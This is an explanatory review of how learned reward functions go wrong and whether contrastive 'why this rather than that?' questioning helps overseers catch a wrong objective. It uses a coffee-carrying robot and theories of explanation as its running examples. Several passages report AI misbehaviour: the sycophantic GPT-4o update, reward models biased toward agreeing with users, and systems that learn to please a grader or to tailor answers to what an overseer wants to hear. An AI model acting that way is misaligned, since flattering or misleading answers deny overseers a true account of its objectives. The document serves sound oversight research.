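# Interactive questioning as a way to check what an AI system has learned to want

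## How can an AI system learn the wrong preferences without anyone noticing?

Many AI systems learn what to aim for from people, because nobody can fully describe what a good result looks like. Developers show the system a task done well, or ask people which of two results they prefer, and an algorithm infers from this evidence what people want. Robots learn household tasks this way, and chatbots learn which answers to give. But the evidence can be misleading, and a system that has learned the wrong aim may still behave well in every case anyone has checked.

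An overseer, the person who checks what the system has learned, is therefore needed. The overseer can read an explanation of the system's aims, or ask the system over several turns why it does one thing rather than another. Researchers do not yet know whether questioning catches errors that reading misses. The answer depends partly on how such errors arise and why they stay hidden.

### Reward functions, features and weights

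An objective is whatever a system's behaviour is directed at bringing about, whether or not it exists anywhere as a formula. Where there is a formula, it usually takes the form of a reward function: a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a score, which the system tries to make high. The simplest reward functions add up a few measurable aspects of an outcome, called features. Each feature comes with a weight, a number that sets how much it counts:

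R = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + (weight n × feature n)

A negative weight makes the feature a penalty. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), they argued that this linear form keeps the computation feasible and is generally sufficient, because the features themselves can include any curves and thresholds. The form also works with features described in words. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model with 50 features to HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements on chatbot replies. The feature "includes educational content" got a weight of 0.283, and "implies a misunderstanding" got −0.215.

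Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a robot that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. A simplified version with invented numbers has three features: how far the cup tilts, how long the path is, and how close the path comes to a laptop. The laptop's owner minds all three. The robot has learned the right weights for tilt and length, but its weight for closeness to the laptop is zero.

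| | Cup tilt | Path length | Nearness to laptop | Person's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's weights | −4 | −1 | −3 | | |
| Robot's learned weights | −4 | −1 | 0 | | |
| Path A (direct) | 0 | 5 | 2 | −11 | −5 |
| Path B (detour) | 0 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

With the person's weights, path A scores (−4 × 0) + (−1 × 5) + (−3 × 2) = −11 and path B scores −8, so path B, the detour, is better. With the robot's weights, path A scores −5 and path B still scores −8, so the robot takes path A, past the laptop.

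This error is hard to see because the two reward functions differ only when a laptop is near. Subtracting one from the other cancels the tilt and length terms and leaves −3 × nearness to the laptop. In a room without a laptop, that difference is zero, so both functions give every path the same score and pick the same best path. An overseer could watch a thousand deliveries there without seeing a mistake.

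The error may stay hidden even when there is a laptop on the table. Suppose the detour were 12 units long instead of 8. The person would now score it at −12, worse than the −11 for the direct path, and would want the robot to go past the laptop. The robot would do so, but for an incomplete reason. When neither path tilts the cup, the two sets of weights lead to different choices only if the shorter path runs closer to the laptop and the detour's extra length is less than three times the nearness to the laptop it avoids. Ordinary use may seldom meet both conditions.

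### How a system infers preferences

The robot cannot directly access the person's weights. Instead, it infers a reward function or objective that represents the person's preferences from human feedback, usually demonstrations or comparisons.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm, and the algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrated paths score well compared with the alternatives. People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual model allows for error by making the probability of a path proportional to exp(β × R), where R is the path's score and β measures how reliably the person chooses high-scoring paths. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the best path becomes nearly certain. The algorithm then chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

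With comparisons, the person only has to pick one of two paths. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into the probability of each answer:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two paths' scores. Path B scores 3 points higher than path A under the person's weights, so the formula predicts that the person will choose B about 95% of the time. Under the robot's learned weights, B scores 3 points lower, and the predicted figure is about 5%. If the person chose B, that one answer would favor the person's weights over the learned ones by roughly twenty to one. But when both paths stay clear of the laptop, the two sets of weights give exactly the same prediction, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish them.

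Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat both kinds of feedback as choices that rule out some of the possible weights. If the person never makes mistakes, a preference for B over A means that the three extra units of length lower the reward by no more than the two units of nearness do. With the weight for length at −1, the weight for the laptop must then be −1.5 or lower. The answer shows that the laptop matters, but not exactly how much. A single demonstration rules out more weights, because the person chose that path over all the others. Demonstrations narrowed the weights most when Larian and colleagues allowed only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited.

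Some ambiguity remains however much data there is. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the inference problem ill-posed, because many different weightings produce the same observed behaviour. Which weightings these are depends on the setting in which the person gives feedback. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that parts of the reward cannot be estimated from a single fixed environment, however many demonstrations the expert gives. Demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. This result assumes that the developers already have the right list of features, because a second environment will not add one they left out, such as laptops.

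### Where wrong objectives come from

The robot could have arrived at its zero in several ways. Merker and colleagues concentrate on features that demonstrations leave unspecified. It is hard to keep a cup upright, avoid collisions and watch the distance to the laptop all at once, so a person may attend to the cup and let that distance vary. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which measures how much attention it received. In their formula for the probability of a path, β and the feature's weight appear only as a product, so a person who cares about the laptop but did not attend to it (weight −3, β = 0) produces the same pattern of paths as a person who does not care at all (weight 0). The researchers point out that existing methods implicitly treat inconsistent behaviour as a sign of a low weight, which is the wrong conclusion about someone who was merely busy with the cup.

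A different kind of error comes from features that occur together in training. If the laptop always stood beside the longest route, a penalty on length alone would explain all the person's choices, and the algorithm would not need to consider the laptop. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this kind of failure in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. A reward function trained on 52,326 comparisons predicted the preferred outcome in 97.6% of new cases, and an overseer who relied on that figure would have approved it. But in nearly all the training examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the function tracked the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so a robot trained on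 this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward function gave it more than twice the other robot's score.

Adding more data of the same kind does not stop a model from relying on irrelevant features. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, trace this reliance to two properties of the training data. The irrelevant feature may be more common in the preferred answers, or it may vary together with a feature that matters, so that the model attributes some of that feature's effect to it. Both properties persist as the dataset grows, at least in simplified models that can be analyzed mathematically. Large systems show the same symptoms. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models, the networks that score a language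 model's answers during training, still have several biases at once, including a bias toward answers that agree with the user.

Finally, a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use for training, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Agents rewarded for getting the coin can learn to run to the right, as *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, as the pursuit of a proxy goal that leads to similar behaviour in training but different behaviour in new settings. A system that judges computer code can have the same problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that even if every label in the training data is correct,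 the system may learn to predict either what is correct or what the human engineer would say. Training rewards both equally, and the two predictions differ only on code that fools the engineer.

An agent in an unfamiliar setting can make consistent choices instead of floundering, which makes a wrong goal harder to notice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in new combinations. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Goals learned early in training also persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else. These are small agents in toy mazes, but the results make it plausible that a system with the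 wrong goal will look purposeful and competent.

### A documented case

*Where the goblins came from* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, traces one such error in a commercial system. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No failing test pointed to a cause. In November 2025 staff found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, but they were not very worried. Some months later they noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

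The investigators then compared pairs of outputs for the same task, with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style had given higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. It had therefore reinforced a feature that merely accompanied the intended style. The habit had also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, and GPT-5.5 was already in training before anyone found the cause. The goblins did little harm and were unusually easy to catch because a search can count a word. That method would not reveal a reward that mistakenly favored flattery or sounding certain.

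In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that told users what they wanted to hear, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor. Before the release, the company's fixed evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers who talked with the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, and afterwards resolved to give interactive testing more weight. This is at best suggestive evidence for interactive questioning, because the testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy and were trying the model out rather than asking it to explain itself.

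### Reading an explanation and asking questions

A static explanation is fixed in advance and the same for everyone, with no chance to ask for more. For the coffee robot, it might be a paragraph saying that the robot keeps the cup level and prefers short paths. In interactive questioning, the overseer asks a series of questions, choosing each new one based on earlier answers. No adequately sized experiment has yet directly tested whether overseers find a wrong objective more often by interactive questioning, especially with contrastive questions ("why this rather than that?"), than by reading a static explanation. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related settings such as tutoring. This evidence is easy to misread because "interactive" covers three things that can occur separately.

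An overseer who can choose what to ask, and who worries about electronics, can ask about them directly, whereas a reader gets whatever the writer thought important. Choosing the questions does not require a conversation, since the overseer could submit ten in the morning and collect the answers at night. The robot can also do the choosing. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), it picks the comparisons that bear on the features it is least sure of.

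Naming an alternative means comparing what the system did with something else it could have done, and a printed page can do this too. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) shows a car that drives straight on and earns 4 points beside a version that swerves towards the other lane and earns 2. From the pair, a reader can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. Researchers can also use contrast to test a system without asking it anything. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes teaching a model that its grader likes a certain style of code. If the model then writes in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. The researchers therefore made the grader conflict with another authority, so that the model had to choose between them.

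Following up is the only one of these that needs several turns. The overseer asks what the robot takes into account, the robot mentions tilt and length but not the laptop, and the overseer notices and asks about the laptop.

An experiment that gives one group a chat window and another group a page of text changes all of this at once, and the people with the chat window often see more information as well. To attribute a benefit to the interaction itself, researchers need a content-matched control, a comparison group that gets the same information without the exchange. If most of the benefit came from naming alternatives, developers could give overseers a page of well-chosen contrasts instead of a conversation, but no page would be enough if the benefit came from following up.

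## What does a why-question ask, and what does naming an alternative add?

When the coffee robot carries a cup past the laptop, its overseer may well ask "Why that path?" Several answers would be true, but only some would help the overseer discover that the robot gives laptops no weight. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what such a question leaves unspecified and what changes when the asker names an alternative. They mostly studied scientific and everyday explanations, but their ideas also apply to the robot.

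### The parts of a why-question

In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. One of his examples is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who stresses "Adam" wants to know why Adam ate it rather than somebody else. If the stress is on "apple", the question is why he did not choose another fruit, and if it is on "eat", the question may be why he did not hand the apple back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the last question but a poor answer to the one about the fruit, although both use the same words and concern the same event.

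Van Fraassen therefore describes a why-question as a combination of three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the statement that the asker wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which specifies the kind of reason the asker wants, such as a cause, a motive or a function. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is correct only if P and A are true, the other members of X are false, and A is the kind of reason R specifies. Philosophers often call P the fact and each other member of X a foil. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* describes explaining, roughly, as showing what singled out the fact from among these possibilities.

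"Why that path?" gives the topic but not the contrast class. People usually manage without naming it because the context makes the intended alternatives clear, but a robot and its overseer may not share that context. Suppose a third path, C, is as short as the direct path A and just as close to the laptop, but would require the robot to tilt the cup to get past a vase. The robot can answer, "Because path C would have tilted the cup." This is true and meets all of van Fraassen's conditions, but a robot with the right weights would also have preferred A to C, so the overseer learns nothing about the error. "Why not go around the laptop?" makes the detour, path B, the foil. The robot's only true answer is now that the detour is three units longer, and an overseer who worries about the laptop can see that the robot carried the coffee past it to save three units.

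Some correct answers are better than others. Van Fraassen grades them by how probable A is, how strongly A favours P over the other members of X, and how A compares with other available answers. He is less confident about this part of his theory, but it includes the useful point that an answer can favour an outcome while making it less likely. Suppose there are a thousand possible outcomes. Ten have a probability of 9.9% each, and the other 990 share the remaining 1%. Given the answer, one of the ten has a probability of 9%, and the other 999 outcomes have about 0.1% each. The answer has slightly lowered that one outcome's probability, but it strongly favours the outcome because it leaves it far more likely than any other.

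An answer can also lose its value when a better one makes it irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, so "Janet is a woman" seemed to explain why it rejected Janet. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to the departments that were harder to get into. Once the asker knows that Janet applied to the history department, her sex explains nothing further. "Because the path follows the edge of the table" could fail in the same way if paths along the edge tend to be short and the robot responds only to length.

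### The tower and the shadow

The relevance relation can change what a question asks as much as the contrast class can. Van Fraassen imagines a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is impudent if the father wanted a reason such as that guests were coming. But it is the answer he needs if the two are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

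Van Fraassen uses a longer story to argue that a change of purpose can even reverse an explanation. The height of a tower normally explains the length of its shadow, and not the other way round, although anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate either from the other. In the story, a guest at a French country house complains that a tower's long shadow spoils tea on the terrace. His host, the Chevalier, explains the shadow by the tower's height. He says he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. That night a maid tells the guest that the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed another maid, whom he had loved. She says he made it that tall because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love at every sunset. Van Fraassen holds that in this context the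 length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

Wesley Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, is tempted to protest that the Chevalier's earlier desire for such a shadow explains the height, and not the shadow itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* adds that the maid's account could instead explain what the tower's height was for. On either reading, causes explain effects and not the reverse, whatever anyone is interested in. This objection is persuasive, but people can still use the same words to ask for different kinds of reason, and that is what matters to an overseer. A true answer to "Why that path?" could be about the angles of the robot's joints or about the shortness of the path. Only the second concerns the robot's objective, so an overseer who is checking the objective should make clear that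 the question is about that.

This is awkward for anyone writing a static explanation, such as a page about the coffee robot, because they have to guess which of their readers' questions to answer. Van Fraassen argues that an event has no single complete explanation of which each person grasps a part. An omniscient being, he says, would have all the information needed to answer any particular question, but that information is not itself an explanation. The answers can't always be added together either, because one may vary what another holds fixed. After a fatal car crash, a mechanic may blame the brakes, taking the tall shrubs at the corner as given, while a town planner blames the shrubs and takes the brakes as given.

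### Could any truth explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that this theory makes explanation far too easy. As Salmon later restated the problem, the formal account does not restrict the relevance relation R. In logic a relation is just a set of pairs, so for any fact P and any true statement A, however unrelated, anyone may define R as the set whose only member is the pair of A and ⟨P, X⟩. A is then relevant by definition, and "because A" explains P.

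Their example is the death of John F. Kennedy on 22 November 1963. The contrast class consists of his dying on other days of that year or surviving the year, and the relevance relation is "astral influence". An astrologer answers by citing the position of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth. That description is true, and the astrologer's theory makes 22 November far more probable than any other date. Judged by that theory, no rival answer does better, so the answer scores as high as possible on all three of van Fraassen's tests.

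Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen with an argument they credit to Alan Richardson. They argue that van Fraassen restricts relevance outside his formal definitions, when he writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science limits the possible reasons, and the asker's interests select among those that remain. Accepted science has no place for astral influence, so the right response to the astrologer's question is to reject it, and grading answers to it makes no sense.

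Kitcher and Salmon argue that if van Fraassen defends his account by restricting relevance, he must accept that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what people can observe, which he denies in his philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the restriction also makes his account of little use when scientists disagree about whether a model explains something rather than whether it is true. Van Fraassen's defenders can reply that nobody has a better general account. Salmon admits that it is hard to say what makes a relation a genuine relevance relation. Logical deduction is not enough. If Horace is on a school board whose members are all bald, it follows that Horace is bald, but this does not explain why he is bald.

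The defence works poorly for an overseer because it relies on accepted science. An educated listener already knows that the planets do not cause assassinations, but an overseer is asking because they do not yet know what affects the robot's choices. Suppose the robot answers that it went past the laptop "because the laptop was closed". The overseer has no grounds for rejecting this as irrelevant, although the robot has no feature for whether a laptop is open or closed. A reason can be true and sound relevant without having affected the choice. The overseer therefore also needs some assurance of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour, and analysing the question cannot provide that assurance.

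### What differs between the fact and the foil

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton sets a stricter test for answers to "why P rather than Q?" In *Making a Difference*, he says that in the standard case the answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. A drought can explain why India had a famine this year rather than in earlier years, if those years were not dry. It cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than another country that also had a drought. A better answer to that question may be that only India had failed to store enough food. The test resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where something happened with a similar case where it did not, and looks for what differs between them.

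Lipton argues that naming an alternative, or foil, makes a vague question definite. Asking why something happened often means asking what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened, and there may be far too many possibilities. A runner who won a race could have lost it in many ways, but naming the rival who might have won narrows them down. The foil also holds fixed whatever it has in common with the actual event, including similarities the asker does not know about.

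Naming an alternative is especially useful for finding faults. Lipton imagines owning a car that belches black smoke and receiving a complete explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes in that explanation would also cause the car to run normally, so removing one might only stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is far more likely to lead to the fault. Similarly, a full account of how the coffee robot came to take path A would include its correct weights for tilt and length, but would not show its overseer which part was wrong. If the overseer asks "Why past the laptop rather than round it?", tilt can be ruled out because the cup stays level on both paths. The only remaining reason for the robot's choice is the length of the detour.

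A badly chosen foil can hide the fault in the same way. If the overseer asks why the robot took path A rather than another path equally close to the laptop, a correct answer will leave out closeness because the two paths share it.

Lipton also leaves open what an answer should include when fact and foil differ in several ways, and some of the differences favour the fact while others favour the foil. If the detour were 12 units long, the robot would go past the laptop whether it had the right weight or a weight of zero, and in both cases it could truthfully answer, "Because the detour is longer." With the right weight, closeness to the laptop would have counted against the direct path, but not enough to change the decision. Lipton's test only requires a cause of the choice the robot made, and closeness was not a cause of it. To tell the two robots apart, the overseer would also have to ask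 whether anything had counted in favour of the detour.

### Do contrastive questions reduce to plain ones?

Some philosophers have doubted that the foil adds anything. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "P rather than Q" is equivalent to "P and not Q". On this view, it might be enough to explain P and add that P ruled out Q. Lipton answers with cases in which P does not rule out Q. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease that develops only from untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Jones could have had paresis too, but it makes sense to ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, and the answer may be that only Smith had syphilis.

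The reduction also fails when only one alternative can happen. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams run especially well and Christie does not. The altitude can explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. If explaining a contrast only required explaining Johnson's victory and adding that a race has one winner, the altitude would explain both contrasts or neither.

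David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. In *Causal Explanation*, he distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones, which ask why P happened rather than Q. According to Lipton, Lewis requires a contrastive answer to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, when it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. In that case the invitation fails Lipton's own test, because an invitation from Oxford would be a counterpart to the one from Monash.

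Philosophers also disagree about whether all explanations are contrastive, even answers to a plain "why?" Yafeng Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, considers this a dispute about language rather than the nature of explanation. An overseer does not need to settle it. A more important question is whether the asker's interests, which determine the foil, also make the answer subjective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that interests can determine what someone wants explained without determining whether a given answer explains it. An overseer may choose the detour as a foil because they are worried about the laptop, but whether the robot rejected the detour for its length is a fact about the robot.

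### What the asker does not yet know

An answer can be true and fit the contrast but still tell the asker nothing new. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) treats explaining as part of a conversation, in which a good answer fills the particular gap in the asker's knowledge. To find the gap, the answerer may have to work out a contrast the asker has not stated. Someone who asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan may be wondering why it did so in 1945 but did not drop one on North Korea in 1951. A relevant answer is that in 1945 it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. Saying that the United States was at war would not help, because it was at war both times.

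Hilton draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation assume everyone is cooperating. *Grice's Cooperation Principle and Conversational Maxims* explains that each speaker is expected to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. More specific rules, called maxims, follow from this principle. Hilton applies them to causal explanations, which should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear.

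The maxims help determine what an answer can leave out. A fire needs oxygen and a spark, but people normally mention only the spark, because everyone knows about the oxygen. *Attribution in conversational context* describes experiments on how people adapt explanations to what the asker already knows. The results support the view that people ordinarily name an abnormal condition as the cause, rather than something that regularly accompanies the effect.

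Leaving things out is efficient, but it can mislead a listener who holds a false belief. Suppose the robot gives the laptop no weight, so it explains only that it went past the laptop because the detour was longer. An overseer who takes it for granted that the robot avoids electronics may wrongly assume that it considered the laptop and judged the risk to be small. An answerer who knew what the overseer believed could add, "The laptop made no difference." The writer of a fixed page can correct only the misunderstandings they foresee, but in a conversation the overseer's next question can reveal others. This is the strongest argument for interaction that these theories offer, though it assumes that the answerer is cooperative and knows its own reasons.

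Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought these ideas into explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. In a 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He drew on more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people want to know why one thing happened rather than some alternative (the "foil"), that they select a few causes from many, and that they find causes more useful than probabilities. He also stressed that explaining is social, because it depends on what the explainer thinks the listener believes.

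Miller gives two practical reasons for taking contrastive questions seriously. People tend to ask them when something surprises them, so the foil shows what they expected to happen. The answer is also easier to give and to follow, because it only has to cover what differs between the two cases. A robot asked "Why not round the laptop?" can infer that the overseer expected it to keep away from laptops. A cooperative robot can use this to address the misunderstanding, but a system trained to please people could equally use it to guess which answer the overseer would like to hear.

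### When the question assumes something false

In van Fraassen's theory, anyone who asks a why-question presupposes that the topic is true, that every other member of the contrast class is false, and that there is at least one true reason of the kind requested. If any of these presuppositions is false, the proper response is a corrective answer, which denies it. Salmon's example is "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?" Someone who knows only that Hoffa, an American union leader, disappeared should not try to answer it. If someone asks why an unstable atomic nucleus decayed at one moment and not another, the answer may be that there is no reason, because according to the best available theories such decays just happen.

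Corrective answers could be particularly valuable to an overseer. Suppose the robot takes the detour because a vase blocks the direct path, and the overseer, pleased, asks, "Why did you keep away from the laptop?" The topic is true, since the robot did keep away from the laptop. But the overseer is asking what the robot was trying to achieve by keeping away, and it was not trying to achieve anything by that. Van Fraassen describes a similar case in which he gets up at seven after a milkman's clatter wakes him. If someone asks what caused him to get up, the noise is a good answer. If they want to know his motive, he would reply, "No reason, really." The robot could likewise reply, "Keeping away from the laptop was not one of my aims. There was a vase in the way." That would alert the overseer to the missing weight. "Because the detour was safer" would be a more natural reply, and could even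 be true, but it would strengthen the overseer's false belief that the robot was trying to avoid the laptop.

An overseer who relies on such questions therefore needs to know whether the system will correct a false presupposition or go along with it. The overseer can test this by asking a question with a presupposition they know is false, such as "Why did the robot stop at the window?" when it did not stop there.

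### Who thinks of the foil?

These theories concern what makes an answer good, and they do not imply that an overseer will think of the revealing question. Van Fraassen leaves the contrast class to the context, and Lipton starts from questions in which someone has already named the foil. Miller's point about surprise suggests that overseers may often miss the revealing question, since a wrong objective is hardest to detect when the behaviour is what they expected. In a room without a laptop, nothing about the robot's path would lead its owner to ask about electronics. Even with a laptop on the table, an owner who never thinks about spilled coffee will notice only that the robot delivered it quickly.

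The theories also don't imply that whoever thinks of the foil must ask the questions. One overseer or developer who realises that laptops might matter can write down the contrast for everyone else to read.

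## How is "why this rather than that?" answered from a learned reward?

Van Fraassen and Lipton described what a good contrastive answer contains, but a robot also needs a way to produce one. If its reward function is a weighted sum of features, it can subtract one option's score from the other's, feature by feature. But many learned rewards are neural networks whose internal numbers a reader can't interpret. Researchers then have to search for informative contrasts or have the system learn a more readable reward.

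### Subtracting one score from another

Because a path's score is a weighted sum, subtracting path B's score from path A's gives one term for each feature:

R(A) − R(B) = w₁ × [f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + w₂ × [f₂(A) − f₂(B)] + … + wₙ × [fₙ(A) − fₙ(B)]

Here w₁ is the weight of the first feature and f₁(A) is that feature's value on path A. A positive term is a reason for choosing A, and a negative term is a reason against it. If both paths have the same value for a feature, its term is zero, much as Lipton's test leaves out causes that the fact and the foil share.

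The coffee robot's direct path, A, has values of 0 for tilt, 5 for length and 2 for nearness to the laptop. The detour, path B, has values of 0, 8 and 0. Suppose path C, which tilts the cup, is now slightly shorter than A, with values of 2, 4 and 2.

| | Cup tilt | Path length | Nearness to laptop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B, robot's weights | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| A rather than B, person's weights | 0 | +3 | −6 | −3 |
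| A rather than C, robot's weights | +8 | −1 | 0 | +7 |
| A rather than C, person's weights | +8 | −1 | 0 | +7 |

If the overseer asks "Why A rather than B?", the robot can answer that the shorter path gained 3 points and that the laptop made no difference. The person's sum includes −6 for the laptop. An overseer who cares about the laptop can tell that its value shouldn't be zero, even without knowing the right number. But if the overseer asks "Why A rather than C?", the robot's reasons match the person's exactly.

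The error in each term is the error in that feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the two paths on that feature. The robot's weight for nearness is 3 too high. Its answer is therefore off by 6 when it compares paths A and B, which differ by 2 units of nearness, but has no error when it compares A and C, which have the same nearness. Even an honest and exact answer can reveal a wrong weight only if the foil differs from the chosen path on that feature.

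The breakdown can also reveal an error that doesn't change the robot's choice. If the detour were 12 units long, both sets of weights would favour A, but the person's would give +7 for length and −6 for the laptop, while the robot's would give +7 for length and 0 for the laptop. A full list of terms also includes whatever counted in favour of the rejected path, which Lipton's test does not require.

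### Which reasons to report

An agent that acts step by step usually compares actions by their Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then carries on as usual, with later rewards often counting for less. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues had agents learn a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, such as penalties for using fuel or crashing. They subtract one action's values from another's and show the differences, which they call a reward difference explanation, as a bar chart. The method needs a reward that already comes in meaningful parts.

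A chart with many bars is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose the reasons for an action are worth +5, +4 and +1, and the reasons against it are worth −6 and −1. The reasons against add up to 7, and the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs them is +5 and +4. To show why both are needed, the explanation adds the smallest set of negative reasons that would outweigh the +5 alone, which is just the −6, so the reader sees three reasons instead of five. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several later studies combine such breakdowns with other kinds of explanation.

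This shortening is risky for an overseer because the coffee robot's error appears as a zero, and a zero is never one of the most important reasons. Wording the answer differently can reduce the risk. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses sentence templates in which a robot's choice is "due to" one feature and "not due to" others. With such a template, the coffee robot would answer that it chose path A due to its length and not due to its distance from the laptop.

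Juozapaitis and colleagues give an example in which breaking down an agent's Q-values by type of reward exposed a fault. An agent in a small grid world stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its separate Q-values showed that it expected to collect gold as well if it did not end the game by taking the treasure. Its training method had estimated the value of gold as if the agent would go on to pursue gold alone, which it never did. So the numbers behind a contrastive answer can be wrong about what the agent will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that a different training method avoids this, at least when the agent can store a separate value for every situation and action. They used their own case studies to show that their charts were useful, but did not test whether other people could use the charts to find faults.

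### Contrasts for a reward nobody can read

A neural network may have millions of weights, none of which represents tilt or laptops. An overseer can still give it two courses of action and compare the scores, but the difference is a single number that doesn't show what caused it. To find the cause, the overseer needs pairs of actions that are alike in most respects.

The counterfactual trajectory explanations of Wehner and colleagues, which the car that swerves illustrated earlier, are pairs of this kind. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions. Each explanation shows a stretch of what the agent did and an alternative stretch that starts from the same situation, together with the average reward that the learned function gives to each. An algorithm chooses the pair by scoring candidates on six criteria:

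- Validity: the two stretches receive very different rewards.
- Proximity: they are otherwise similar.
- Diversity: the pair differs from those already shown, for example in its length or starting time.
- State importance: the pair starts at a moment when the agent strongly favours some actions over others.
- Realisticness: the alternative is something an agent trained on this reward might plausibly do, so it should itself score well.
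- Sparsity: both stretches are short.

The algorithm scales each criterion to a range of 0 to 1 and computes a weighted sum. The weights are part of the explanation method, not the reward it explains. Wehner and colleagues tried 30 random sets of weights and kept the set that produced the most instructive explanations.

They built two algorithms to generate the alternatives. One adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in game-playing programs. Starting from a situation in the original run, it tries possible actions, continues at random to a stopping point, scores the resulting pair, and uses that score to decide which branches to explore further. It then commits to the most promising action and repeats the process. The simpler algorithm, Deviate and Continue, makes three moves that depart from the original run, then lets the agent behave as usual until a random stopping point. Both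 algorithms try every starting situation and keep the best pair. The tree search found better pairs by the six criteria, averaging 1.44 against 1.32, but took about 15 seconds per explanation instead of 5.

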